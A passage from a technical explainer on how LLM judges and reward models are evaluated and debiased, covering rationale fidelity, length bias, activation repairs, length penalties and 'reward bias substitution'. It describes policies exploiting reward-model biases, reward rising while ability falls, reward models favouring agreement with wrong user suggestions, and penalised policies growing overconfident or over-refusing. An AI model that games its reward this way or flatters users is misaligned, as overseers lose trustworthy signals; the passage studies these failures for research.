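An expert might write that the well-reasoned answer makes the price easy to check because it shows the $60. That comment would be left off the list unless the expert also complained that the other answer omitted the $60. A judge trained on such lists could become good at finding missing or false steps but learn little about what makes a sound explanation easy to follow.

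### Does the policy improve?

Wang and colleagues tested whether their better judge also trains a better language model. They used each of their two judges to train the same model and evaluated the results on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark with sections for difficult prompts and creative writing. In creative writing, the model scored 62.0% with the judge trained on verdicts alone and 69.1% with the other judge. On difficult prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, but their confidence intervals overlap, so this gain is less certain.

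Lai and colleagues looked at the connection more directly. They define spurious correctness as the share of the judge's correct verdicts where its reasons missed the decisive points in a reference rationale. Their fidelity score is the share of all comparisons where both the verdict and the reasons were right.

Two open models show why these measures are useful. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B chose the preferred response 74.1% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%. However, spurious correctness was 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B, giving fidelity scores of 44.5% and 30.6%. The researchers used each model as the judge in training a smaller policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B became much worse on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions. Reward rose steadily in both runs, so reward alone would not have revealed the decline.

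Across seven judges, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.947 with the average performance of the policies trained with them, compared with 0.366 for verdict accuracy. The fidelity correlations on two other benchmarks were also above 0.9. But the sample is small, and six of the seven judges were versions of two Qwen models. Judges with better reasons may also differ in other ways that help training.

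The training experiment is better evidence because it starts from the same model each time. Lai and colleagues' method, also called R-Align, gives a judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and its reasons agree with the reference, and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit for finding some of the reasons.

| Judge, starting from Qwen3-14B | Right verdicts | Spurious correctness | Policy's average score |
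|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The policy scored 53.9 before reinforcement learning, so training the judge on verdicts alone barely helped. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, it made the policy slightly worse. R-Align improved the policy with both sizes of judge. All the policies had the same penalty for answers much longer than a reference answer, so extra length is unlikely to fully explain the improvement.

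With the 14-billion-parameter R-Align judge, the policy's scores rose a great deal on three benchmarks of general conversation and fell slightly on the other five, which covered mathematics, science, code and instruction-following. R-Align mostly limited the losses in mathematics that came with training on verdicts alone. None of these benchmarks scores the explanation separately from the rest of the answer, so the results don't show that the policy explained its solutions better.

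### Are people's reasons the right standard?

Both studies use reasons from outside the judge as the standard and assume that these reasons ultimately represent human judgement. There are several grounds for doubting this.

People may not know why they preferred an answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between paired responses and justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and often defended the response they had rejected.

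One participant had picked a response that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In other cases, participants didn't report the swap but gave a justification that fitted their original choice, so people did not always invent their reasons on the spot.

The swap in Wu's experiment was hard to detect because participants could not see the two responses side by side while they wrote, and the text was unfamiliar. An expert comparing two solutions line by line should detect a swap more often. A reason can also be true and useful even if it played no part in the person's choice. For example, we can check an annotator's claim that the $5 rule fails at $160 without knowing what the annotator was thinking. So the experiment is a strong objection to treating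 written reasons as a record of human reasoning, but a weaker objection to using them as a list of faults.

The list itself can be wrong, however. In the advertisement example, the user wrote only "count limit 100". The experts took this to mean characters, and three of A's four advertisements exceed 100 characters if we count the hashtags. But the whole response is 65 words long. If the user meant 100 words, A kept to the limit, and o3 earned credit for repeating a mistake.

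Two people can also reach the same verdict for different good reasons. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), which had only a few annotators, found that those who agreed on a label could differ in how they justified it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) gives an example of one annotator choosing the same label for different reasons on the text and picture versions of a task. In these studies, annotators decided whether a statement follows from the evidence. The problem may well be worse for preferences, where people can also disagree about what the answer is for. Under rationale consistency, a judge gets no credit for finding a real error that the experts overlooked. To know how bad a score of 0.4 is, we would need to know how well one expert's list matches another's.

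Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning may be valid, but argue that strong models rarely disagree with their reference rationales, which suggests that the decisive reasons are fairly objective. This is only partly convincing, because Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the references and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Its own spurious correctness was the lowest on all three benchmarks, at between 1.6% and 5.6%. Other strong models might agree with it because they are right, or because language models tend to notice the same things. The researchers compared its matching decisions with people's on 53 cases and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90), but this checks only the matching, not the references.

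For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro had experts' comments to summarise. For the other two benchmarks, it received only the two responses and a label marking the preferred one, with instructions to explain why that response was better. If it found no important difference, it was to justify the label with a minor one, such as tone or formatting. It would therefore give a plausible rationale even for a mistaken or arbitrary label, and a judge could later lose credit for not reproducing that rationale.

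### Checking reasons against the answers

The alternative is to check whether a judge's reasons are true and sufficient, even if nobody else gave the same ones. Sun and colleagues score a rationale on soundness (whether its claims are accurate and its conclusions follow from them), coverage (whether it addresses the important differences between the answers), and decision support (whether its findings are enough to justify the verdict).

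They combine the three scores by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so a very low score on one pulls the result down even when the others are high. For the question about light, the judgement that found the conversion error scored 0.944, 1 and 1, which gives 0.98. The judgement that accepted the five-minute result scored 0.232, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.49. Both judgements fully supported their verdicts, but only the first did so with accurate claims.

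The researchers then trained judges to prefer the better of two rationales, including pairs in which both verdicts were correct. Adding those pairs raised a Llama model's accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. A comparison counted as correct only if the judge was right with the responses in both orders, so these figures are not comparable with the Qwen results. The training also brought the judge's reasons closer to people's, although it never used human rationales, which suggests that the two standards overlap.

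But this method needs a model to decide which differences are important, and GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used, found only 29% of the issues that people had listed in 500 annotated comparisons. In a separate test, the combined score fell in 89.5% of cases when the researchers inserted false evidence into a rationale, but in only 67.4% when they removed important points. The method is better at catching false claims than omissions, so it might be sensible to combine it with human lists.

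Neither standard can establish that a judge's reasons produced its verdict, but experiments can give some indication. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges pairs of summaries and changed only the labels giving each summary's supposed source. Both the rankings and the explanations shifted towards the labels. The shift was smaller when judges had to write down evidence for each criterion before scoring and could not then revise it.

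Sun and colleagues did the reverse, changing an important fact in one response to test whether the judge's reasons changed to match. The Llama judge updated its assessment 64.5% of the time before their training and 88.9% afterwards. A developer could run the same test on the price question by changing the second step of the well-reasoned answer to apply the 25% rise to $80 instead of $60. If the judge still praises that step, it probably did not check the arithmetic.

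## Testing whether a reward model prefers reasoning or length

A Bradley-Terry reward model outputs a score without an explanation, so the developer has to infer from its scores what it rewards. An easy first test is to check whether longer answers score higher. If they do, the model may be rewarding either length itself or reasoning, which also makes answers longer.

### Why a correlation with length proves little

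Suppose a reward model's score is the number of valid steps in an answer. The answer "$75." gets 0, and "The cut leaves $60, so the price is now $75." gets 1. The well-reasoned answer, which gives both the $60 and the $15, gets 2. The scores rise with length, even though length isn't used to calculate them.

A correlation between reward and length across many prompts is even harder to interpret. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so we could add 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt without changing any of the model's predictions. If that prompt had long answers, the overall correlation would go up. Developers should at least calculate the correlation separately for each prompt.

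Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate length from the content that comes with it. They assume that an answer's quality depends on the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept the answer. It reflects properties such as correctness and consistency, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy (roughly, how hard the text is to predict from the question). It tends to grow with length.

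They tested this with GPT-4 as the judge, comparing altered answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. They repeated an answer three times, which made it much longer without adding information, and the repeated answers won fewer than half of their comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also won fewer than half, even though they had a similar information mass to the ordinary answers. They then asked for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers won most often, followed by ordinary ones and then concise ones.

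GPT-4 was therefore not rewarding word count alone. But entropy doesn't measure whether the reader needs the information. A paragraph on the history of percentages would add a lot of information mass to the well-reasoned answer without helping anyone check the price. Asking for detail may also have made the answers more accurate, so the second experiment doesn't fully isolate information mass. A trained reward model may also behave differently from GPT-4.

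Separating information mass from desirability helps us describe the five answers to the price question. The terse and well-reasoned answers differ mostly in information mass. The fluent wrong answer probably has about as much information as the well-reasoned one, but is much less desirable. The padded answer is the longest but adds little information or desirability.

### How much reward came from longer answers

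Researchers had known for years that RLHF makes answers longer, but had mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes as preferences. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse replies.

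The researchers grouped answers from before and after PPO into 20-token length bands, then compared the average reward within each band. An increase within a band can't be due to answers being more than 20 tokens longer. The rest of the gain in reward came from the policy's answers moving into bands for longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
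| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The share was smaller on Stack, probably in part because answers there were already close to the length limit.

Like a correlation, these figures don't separate the effect of length from the effect of reasoning that makes an answer longer. If a policy learned to add a missing reason, its answers would move into a longer band, and the method would count the gain as due to length. The estimated shares due to length are therefore probably too high, though we can't tell by how much.

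The second experiment avoids this problem by replacing the reward model with a formula:

Reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The target length for WebGPT was 156 tokens. A 78-token answer earned a reward of 0.5 and a 156-token answer earned 1, regardless of content. Singhal and colleagues compared three alternatives with the starting model: the policy trained on this length reward, the policy trained with the reward model, and the longest of eight answers from the starting model. The table shows how often each beat the starting model.

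| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone gave nearly the same improvement as training on a reward model built from thousands of preferences. The judges were simulated annotators based on OpenAI models, and they may have favoured long answers. But such a preference can't be the whole explanation, because on RLCD the length-trained policy won more often than the longest of eight answers did, even though its answers were shorter, averaging 98 tokens compared with 117.

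The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped the policy from repeating itself to make answers longer, so it learned to write more descriptive ones. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A reward for length can apparently produce some useful content if something else discourages nonsense.

The first version of the study also compared the two trained policies directly. The length-trained policy won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD, but only 43% on Stack. So the other policy learned something beyond length from the reward model, at least for technical questions.

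In the preference data, the preferred answer was the longer one in only 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was between 0.55 and 0.72. The models' predictions remained uncertain for most of the training pairs. Their confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, and so did most of the confident predictions that were wrong.

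Singhal and colleagues also trained a WebGPT reward model on data balanced by length. Its correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%. A correlation near zero can therefore mean that a reward model has learned almost nothing.

### Newer reward models and the GSM8K test

The researchers warned that their results might not apply to larger, closed models or better preference data. Developers of several newer reward models have since curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this worked.

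They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they needed three answers:

1. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, solve the problem 100 times.
2. They checked the final answers and picked one correct solution and one incorrect solution. These averaged 171 and 184 words.
3. They had the same model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length, with more explanation and context but the same final answer. These versions averaged 477 words.

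A reward model then scored all three solutions. The researchers recorded how often the concise correct solution and the verbose correct solution each outscored the incorrect one. These two rates should be equal for a reward model with no length bias. Such a model may still give different scores to long and short answers, as long as the extra words don't decide whether a correct answer beats a wrong one.

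They tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft, and four newer ones. Three of the newer models are from the Skywork family, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time, and the fourth is from the research institute AllenAI.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
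| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 84% for verbose answers almost certainly reflects a preference for long answers. All four newer models penalised verbosity instead. With the AllenAI model, lengthening a correct answer removed most of its advantage over a wrong one. Fein and colleagues consider this an overcorrection, in which a remedy for one bias creates another.

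Part of the penalty may be deserved, because the small model that wrote the long versions may have added errors or irrelevant remarks. The rewriting prompt also asked for more explanation and more context, so we can't tell which of the two lowered the scores.

On RewardBench 2, these newer models' scores correlated positively with length, from 0.27 to 0.47, even though the models penalised long correct answers in mathematics. A developer who saw only these correlations might have been misled into adding another length penalty.

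Hedging lowered scores too. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the beginning of answers to multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer had this phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by 9.4 to 30.6 points for individual models. On the GSM8K questions, hedged correct answers outscored direct incorrect ones only 25% to 47% of the time.

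The newer models usually preferred direct answers, even when they had ranked the options wrongly. Some preference for directness makes sense when the answer is right, but this preference did not depend on whether the confidence was justified. In a test of length, a longer answer that is also more tentative may therefore score lower because it is tentative, not because it is long.

### Removing verbosity from the score

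Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. A reward model calculates its score from a list of internal numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes verbose from concise answers, and removed it.

The researchers averaged the activations for verbose correct answers and subtracted the average for concise correct answers to the same questions. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p. For a new answer with activations h, the repair calculates:

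h_new = h − (p · h) p

The term p · h measures how far the activations point in the verbose direction. The reward model then calculates its score from h_new.

Suppose each answer is represented by two numbers instead of thousands, and that verbose answers average (5, 2) and concise ones (2, 2). The difference is (3, 0), so p is (1, 0). If the score is half the first number plus the second, a long answer at (4, 3) scores 5 and a short one at (1, 3) scores 3.5. The repair changes both to (0, 3), so both score 3.

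On the GSM8K test, the repair reduced the length difference for every model, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

| Reward model | Concise correct, after repair | Verbose correct, after repair | Difference before (points) | Difference after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
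| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The AllenAI model improved the most, gaining 19 points on verbose answers and losing none on concise ones. DeBERTa no longer favours long answers, but it now does slightly worse than guessing, because the repair can remove a bias but can't teach a model to recognise correct solutions.

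Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no serious loss because it is within 5 points, a fairly generous margin. In best-of-64 selection on new GSM8K problems, the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended prompts, the researchers built new directions from open-ended data instead of reusing the mathematical one, so the repair may need fresh examples for each use. They did not test whether policies trained with the repaired models write better answers.

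The same method worked well for hedging, after which the average penalty for a hedged correct answer was at most 1.8 points. It failed for agreement with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured agreeing in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Removing an "agreement" direction from the AllenAI model raised its rate of agreeing with wrong suggestions on GSM8K from 76% to 89%. It also cut the model's agreement with correct suggestions from 96% to 28% on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

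The verbose answers contained more explanation as well as more words, so the direction may partly represent how much an answer explains. If it does, the repair would also remove some of the credit the reward model gives for reasons. The GSM8K test would not reveal this, because all of its answers contain working.

### When the shortest answer scores highest

In the "capital of Italy" test from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the bare answer "Rome" scored highest. The researcher trained the reward model so that its score after each word predicts the final score, which shows where in an answer the score changes. Most reward models can't do this. Given only the first half of each of two responses, an ordinary reward model of the same size picked the better response 60% of the time, compared with 89% for the researcher's model.

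In "It is Rome", the score fell during the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome". In "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", it fell after "Rome" and then partly recovered once the nickname proved correct. Calling Rome "The City of Love" also lowered the score.

With only one such question, the test can't show whether the reward model scores short answers higher only when an explanation is unnecessary or does so in general.

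The same study tested a reward model of this kind on a short algebra solution. The score stayed high through the correct steps and dropped where the solution went from 2y = 2 to y = 2. A developer could check in the same way whether the score rises when the well-reasoned answer reaches "leaves $60". But each score is a prediction about the finished answer, so a rise might only mean that answers with this phrase usually end well.

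### A test with the five answers

The GSM8K test compares concise and longer correct answers, but even the concise ones average 171 words, and no condition gives only the result. A reward model could score both lengths equally and still rate a bare "$75." above the well-reasoned answer. To find out whether it rewards reasoning, we have to compare a bare result with an explanation on a question where the reader needs the explanation.

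The prompt should make that need clear, such as "The till may be wrong. What should the item cost now, and how can I check it?" We also need two new answers. The first changes one digit in the well-reasoned answer, so the cut "takes $25 off $80 and leaves $60". The length and final price stay the same, but one step is false. The second adds the first sentence of the padded answer to the start of the well-reasoned answer, making it longer than the fluent wrong answer without changing its reasoning.

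| Comparison | Should score higher | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Well-reasoned or terse | Well-reasoned | The reward model gives too little credit for reasons, or penalises length |
| Well-reasoned or padded | Well-reasoned | It pays for length |
| Terse or padded | Terse | It pays for length even when the extra text contains no reasons |
| Well-reasoned or the version with $25 | Well-reasoned | It does not check the steps |
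| Terse or right for a wrong reason | Terse | It pays for anything that looks like an explanation |
| Terse or fluent but wrong | Terse | It values an explanation more than a correct answer |
| Well-reasoned with padding or fluent but wrong | Well-reasoned with padding | It penalises length more than it penalises errors |

The third and fifth results are less clear-cut than the others because the terse answer doesn't help the shop assistant check the price either. It is better only because it doesn't waste the shop assistant's time and contains nothing false.

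No single comparison is enough to show what a reward model rewards. The hypothetical model that rewards length passes the first comparison, because the well-reasoned answer is longer than the terse one, but it fails the second and third. A model that rewards short answers fails the first and passes the second and third. One that scores only the final price would give both answers equal scores in the first five comparisons and pass the last two. Only the comparison with the $25 version holds length completely fixed, so it gives the clearest evidence about reasoning.

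A developer would need to repeat this test with many questions, since a reward model might have seen this one before or might handle percentages badly. With 200 questions, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Reporting the pass rate for each comparison is better than reporting one average, because a high rate on the easy comparisons could hide a failure on the first.

The same person or model should write all the versions. If one model wrote the terse answers and another wrote the explanations, the reward model might be responding to their styles. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations between reward scores and the writing styles of particular language models, averaging about 0.1 in size but reaching 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. The versions should also sound equally confident, because hedging can lower the score.

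Finally, the developer should run the comparisons again for the shopper, with a prompt such as "Just tell me the price." The terse answer should now beat the well-reasoned one, and the other six results should stay the same. If the terse answer wins for both readers, the reward model probably favours short answers whatever the reader needs. If the well-reasoned answer wins for both, it probably has a fixed preference for explanations or for length. A fixed length penalty can't correct either fault, because it lowers the well-reasoned answer's score by the same amount for both readers.

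## Correcting a preference for length

Developers can correct a reward model's preference for length in four places: the preference data, the design of the reward model, the scores it produces, and the reward during reinforcement learning. All four corrections can reduce padding, but they can also lower the reward for a well-reasoned answer because its reasons add length.

### Balancing the preference data

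Suppose the longer answer wins 6,000 of 10,000 preference pairs. A developer can discard 2,000 of those wins, so that the longer answer wins half of the remaining 8,000 pairs. A reward model that always picks the longer answer then does no better than chance on these pairs.

A developer who balances the pairs assumes that the labellers' preference for longer answers had nothing to do with quality. But if many of the long answers won because they gave a reason that the short ones left out, the developer is discarding pairs that would teach a reward model to value reasons. The discarded pairs could include one in which the well-reasoned answer beats "$75."

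Balancing left Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model barely better than chance. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues review the results on the other two datasets in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Balancing lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on Stack and 6.9 on RLCD. On Stack, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the new policy won just 44% of the time.

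A developer could instead keep every pair, including those that reward giving reasons, and add new ones in which a padded answer loses to a terse, well-reasoned one. This takes more labelling, though, and too many added pairs would teach the model to favour short answers.

### Scoring quality and length separately

ODIN, a method from Chen and colleagues (2024), gives the reward model two output layers, called heads. One head learns a score that correlates with length, and the other learns a quality score that doesn't. Together they predict the labeller's choice. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score.

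In our made-up scores, the well-reasoned answer beats the terse one by 0.8. Suppose the length head supplies 0.5 of this and the quality head 0.3. Removing the length head leaves a gap of 0.3, and some of the lost 0.5 may have been credit for the $60 step. The two heads can't easily separate the step from its length, because stating the step always adds words. If good answers are longer on average, the quality head can reach zero correlation with length only by underrating long answers or overrating short ones.

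According to Lamparth and colleagues, ODIN brought the correlation close to zero while largely preserving accuracy, and its policies scored better than ordinary ones at the same length. Bu and colleagues (2025) later built their own version and found no advantage. A GPT-4o judge preferred the ODIN policy in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 31%. The ODIN answers were shorter, at 206 tokens against 261, so this test doesn't directly contradict the original comparison at equal length.

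Bu and colleagues also looked at length-sensitive prompts, for which annotators preferred the longer response. Balancing and two-head separation both reduced the correlation with length, but they more than doubled the failure rate on these prompts and lowered overall preference accuracy. After PPO, the policy trained on balanced data wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 at the start. It won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%.

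Their own method keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. It won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, with somewhat shorter answers (228 tokens). This was a single run, but the idea seems right, since the shop assistant needs a longer answer than the shopper. However, the weight only reflects whether a prompt calls for length, so the padded answer would benefit too.

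### Calibrating the finished scores

Huang and colleagues (2025) correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. They plot the scores of many answers against length and fit a smooth curve, using a regression that, at each length, gives the most weight to answers of similar length. To correct an answer's score, they subtract the curve's height at that answer's length.

The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. It raised accuracy on RewardBench by 2.93 points on average across 33 reward models, but accuracy could still have fallen sharply on questions that need a long answer.

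*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows how large the loss can be. It uses RM-Bench, which has an Easy part, where the better answer is more elaborately styled, and a Hard part, where it is plainer. The table shows the accuracy of FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character.

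| FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Calibration raised the score on the Hard part by 30 points and lowered it on the Easy part by 29. A developer who looked only at the overall score would think calibration had no effect.

Calibration can also go wrong because the curve mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose answers to an essay prompt are about 400 tokens long and score about 8, while answers to a factual question are about 50 tokens long and score about 1. The curve rises by 7 points over 350 tokens, or 2 points per 100 tokens. Even if length made no difference to the scores of answers to the same prompt, calibration would lower an answer's score by 2 points relative to one 100 tokens shorter.

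Lamparth and colleagues found such a mismatch in practice. They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt and tested calibration on the same five reward models as in the GSM8K length test. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. One Skywork model went from mildly favouring longer answers (0.09) to clearly penalising them (−0.23).

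On GSM8K, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five models favouring longer solutions. This might be because harder problems have longer solutions with lower scores, so the curve slopes downwards and subtracting it adds points for length. The accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the AllenAI model and changed by less than a percentage point with the others. On AlpacaEval, selections based on calibrated scores beat the original selections 48% to 51% of the time. The activation repair from the previous section did better there for four of the five models and worse for the AllenAI model.

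### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest remedy during reinforcement learning is to charge for every token:

Reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

λ is the number of points deducted for every 100 tokens. The figures below are illustrative. The short answer has 100 tokens and scores 4, while the well-reasoned answer has 200 more tokens and scores 6 points higher.

| λ | Short answer | Well-reasoned answer |
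|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 8 | −4 | −14 |

The extra 200 tokens lower the score by 2λ points, so the ranking flips once λ exceeds 3. In general, extra text raises the final score only if it adds more than λ points per 100 tokens before the penalty.

A length penalty doesn't necessarily remove padding first. Suppose a needed step takes 40 tokens and adds 1 point to the reward, while an enthusiastic opening takes 20 tokens and also adds 1 point. The step adds 2.5 points per 100 tokens and the opening adds 5. With a penalty of λ = 4 points per 100 tokens, the policy would get a higher reward by dropping the step and keeping the opening.

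A fixed λ treats every question and reader alike. Developers also can't simply copy a value that worked with another reward model, because doubling all of a model's scores would mean doubling λ to get the same effect. Some developers avoid part of the problem by rewarding brevity only in correct answers.

Shinoda and colleagues used a penalised reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model called GRM, the penalty reduced the average answer length from 2,193 to 1,571 characters. The policy's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. We can't tell from these win rates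 whether the judge favoured long answers in the first measure or the shorter answers lost something useful.

### Shorter answers, lower accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for side effects of a penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward model from the Skywork family and λ values of 0, 4 and 8. They ran each value with four random seeds.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, the policies also gave a probability that each answer was right.

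| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and the MMLU results showed no problems. On TriviaQA, however, the policy with the largest penalty was wrong more often and more confident. Its confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty probably caused them.

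The researchers call this reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias leads the policy to exploit another. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score poorly, so the policy learns to sound more certain. Miao and colleagues (2025) found that policies they trained with a similar penalty became worse late in training and refused too many requests, but did not compare the refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

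The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect. It is weaker evidence that training began to reward confidence instead of length. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 points of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward model gave the new answers higher scores when they were more confident.

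The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the study used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It capped answers at 256 tokens during training, so a penalty might affect long worked solutions differently.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Reward model benchmarks use existing answers, but after a correction the policy writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can succeed, replace one bias with another, or overcorrect, all with the same benchmark results, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

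A simplified version of their proof uses length, confidence and correctness as its three features. The reward model adds all three to get its score, but only correctness matters to the reader. In the test set, the three features are unrelated. The developer removes length from the score, leaving confidence plus correctness, and confirms on the test set that length no longer has any effect.

Now suppose the developer uses this corrected reward model to train four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their answers. The table shows the effect of the correction on each trained policy, compared with training on the original reward, in standard deviations of each feature. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy has a strength of 1.

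| Length and confidence | Length and correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| Unrelated | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The first two columns are correlations in the starting policy's answers. In the last row, longer answers tend to be more correct, so the original reward for length also encouraged correct answers, and removing it removes that benefit. This effect can't be detected from the test set, because the test answers and their scores are the same in all four cases.

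"Bias substitution" here covers any change in an unwanted feature when quality doesn't improve, including a decrease, such as the fall in confidence in the third row.

The proof assumes that training reaches the best trade-off between reward and drift, and that the test answers come from a different distribution than the starting policy's own. A developer who tests on answers from the starting policy and knows the strength of the drift penalty can estimate the outcome by giving more weight to the answers that training will favour. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

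The proof also shows only that such cases exist. Benchmarks can still be useful. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that reward models' rankings on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-n selection and 0.61 with their performance in PPO. But these correlations are too low to guarantee that a particular correction worked.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and found none with enough evidence to show that the correction worked. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. The evidence for two of these five, including the activation repair that Fein and Lamparth helped develop, comes from the new tests. Twelve more reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out that the bias had moved to another feature. The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect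 on the policy's quality. None measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

Many of the 30 remedies may work well despite the missing evidence, but without it a developer shouldn't adopt one on the strength of its benchmark score.

### Correcting several biases at once

Two newer methods, CIRM and BiasReducer, try to correct several biases together without retraining the reward model.

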